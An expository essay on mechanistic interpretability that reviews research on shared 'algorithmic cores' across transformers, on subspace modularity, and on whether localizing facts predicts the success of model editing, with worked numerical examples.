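Sets of units may be the wrong thing to look for. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) argues that separately trained models may use different circuits for the same task, and that researchers should study what the models have in common. It proposes looking for an "algorithmic core", a small subspace of a model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task.

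To find a core, Schiffman looks for directions in which the activations vary a lot and which also affect the answer. Let each row of H be the model's activations on one input, minus the average over all inputs. Let each row of J be the slope of an output with respect to the activations on one input. The method decomposes their product into components, ordered by strength:

HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The strongest r columns of U, multiplied by Hᵀ, give r directions that span the core. Schiffman then tests whether the core is sufficient by keeping only the part of the activations inside it, and whether it is necessary by removing that part.

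In the simplest experiment, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a sequence that moved randomly between four states. The probability of each next state depended only on the current state. Each model had 64-dimensional activations, but a three-dimensional core was both sufficient and necessary.

The three cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after the best linear mapping between them, their contents had an average correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next position from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how fast the current state's influence on the sequence fades, matched those of the process that generated the data.

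The matching eigenvalues are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they may seem. Take a sequence with two states that stays in its current state 90% of the time. If a model represents the states as 0 and 10, the average is 5. From 10, the expected next value is 9, so the distance from the average shrinks from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. If the model uses 3 and 4 instead, the distance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, again a factor of 0.8. Any two distinct numbers give the same factor, because it comes from the data. Similarly, a three-dimensional core that places the four states at the corners of any tetrahedron will have the right eigenvalues.

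The experiments on six existing language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, are more informative. Schiffman found that a single direction in a late layer was enough for subject-verb agreement. Agreement was scored as the probability that the model prefers plural verbs more strongly on a plural prompt than on a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the preference is always reversed. Keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave at most 0.25, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. In one model, reversing the direction on the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%.

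A score of 0.25 after removal is well below chance, so what remains must favour the wrong verb. The direction therefore isn't the only place that carries information about grammatical number. However, its values on the same prompts were correlated between models, at 0.92–0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62–0.94 between model families.

Disrupting indirect object identification, the task with Anna and Tom, required removing more. At the last token, Schiffman found a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions that could reverse the model's answer, but removing it reduced performance only slightly. To push performance close to chance, Schiffman had to remove subspaces at both the repeated name and the last token, totaling 16 to 143 dimensions.

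Cores that recur across models aren't always identical, even after translation. In three transformers trained on addition modulo 53, all the cores used rotations, but the rotations differed. A core's size can also depend on when training stopped. Longer training with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, increased the cores from about 15 to 50 dimensions because the models added redundant copies of the same computation.

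*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) also finds that different models use different directions. Oskin compared two 12-layer transformers that differed only in their training seed. After he aligned the directions they use to predict tokens, their internal directions for concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as expected for unrelated models. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations into the residual stream before training, and the models that trained successfully reached the same quality whichever rotation they had.

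This is a problem for attempts to match concept circuits across models by residual stream coordinates, but it doesn't mean that circuits never recur. Darade and Thorat found nearly the same attention routes in all three of their models.

### Can subspaces be modules?

A network can store quantities in subspaces and still be modular. Suppose two units store two quantities, a and b, as a + b and a − b. If a = 4 and b = 2, the units have values 6 and 2. The model can recover a as half the sum of these values and b as half their difference.

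Setting the first unit to zero gives (0, 2), from which the model would recover the wrong values for both quantities, a = 1 and b = −1. Setting the second unit to zero also makes both wrong. But removing the direction (1, 1), which carries a, changes the units from (6, 2) to (2, −2), so a becomes 0 and b is still 2. The two quantities use the same units, with a Jaccard index of 1, yet researchers can remove one without affecting the other.

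Saha and colleagues use the same idea to search for modules in subspaces. They rotate the activations, which loses no information, and check whether functions separate along the new axes. A network may therefore be modular even if its circuits share most of their units.

Schiffman's cores could be modules of this kind, but the main experiments don't show that they are. They test each core only on its own task, so we don't know whether the cores for agreement and for indirect objects are perpendicular in the same model, or whether removing one leaves the other intact. Even if a core recurs in six models, we still have to compare it with other cores to tell whether it is a module, as we do with a stable circuit.

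A small subspace can also affect much more than one task. In each of six models, Wang found two directions whose removal destroyed 82–96% of the model's ability to copy repeated text. But removing them also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, the average loss rose by 1.6, so the right token became about five times less likely on a typical prediction (e^1.6 ≈ 5). In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss rose by 8.6.

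### Editing or removing a concept

If a model stored each concept in its own module, one could change or delete a concept by editing that module. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests a version of this idea for individual facts. It uses causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original activations in one place. If the model then recovers the fact, that place seems important for recalling it.

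The researchers edited facts at different layers and checked whether the tracing results predicted how well each edit worked. The choice of layer helped predict success, but adding the tracing result explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. Editing five layers at once instead of one hardly changed this. They also tried an edit that more closely resembles tracing, where the model has to produce the fact from the noisy input. The relationship between the tracing results and the success of these edits was positive but similarly weak.

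One possible reason is that an edit can succeed without changing the place where the model originally stored the fact. Later layers read whatever is in the residual stream, so new weights in another layer could add a strong enough signal to override the old one. Schiffman's result on indirect objects is similar. Changing the subspace at the last token reversed the answer, but removing that subspace left the ability largely intact. Researchers may therefore be able to control an answer from a place where they can't easily delete the knowledge behind it.

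An edit can also change things it shouldn't. Li and Subramani point out that many tasks may depend on the same weight matrix, so changing it to correct one fact could affect other tasks. They cite earlier evidence that editing methods often have such side effects. They think their results apply less directly to methods that change directions in activation space, which don't have to alter a whole component.

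In the example with two 50-unit circuits, someone who wants to remove loops could delete all 50 units of the loop circuit, but that would also remove most of the circuit for conditionals. Deleting only the five units that aren't shared would spare conditionals, but the remaining 45 might still be enough to handle loops. Perfect stability doesn't help with this choice, because it only means that the extraction returns the same 50 units every time.

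Finding the relevant units can still help. Marks and colleagues used them to make a classifier rely less on gender, and could check the result on data where gender and profession were independent. Deleting a concept from a language model would require similar tests, including prompts that describe the concept without naming it and tasks that use related concepts.
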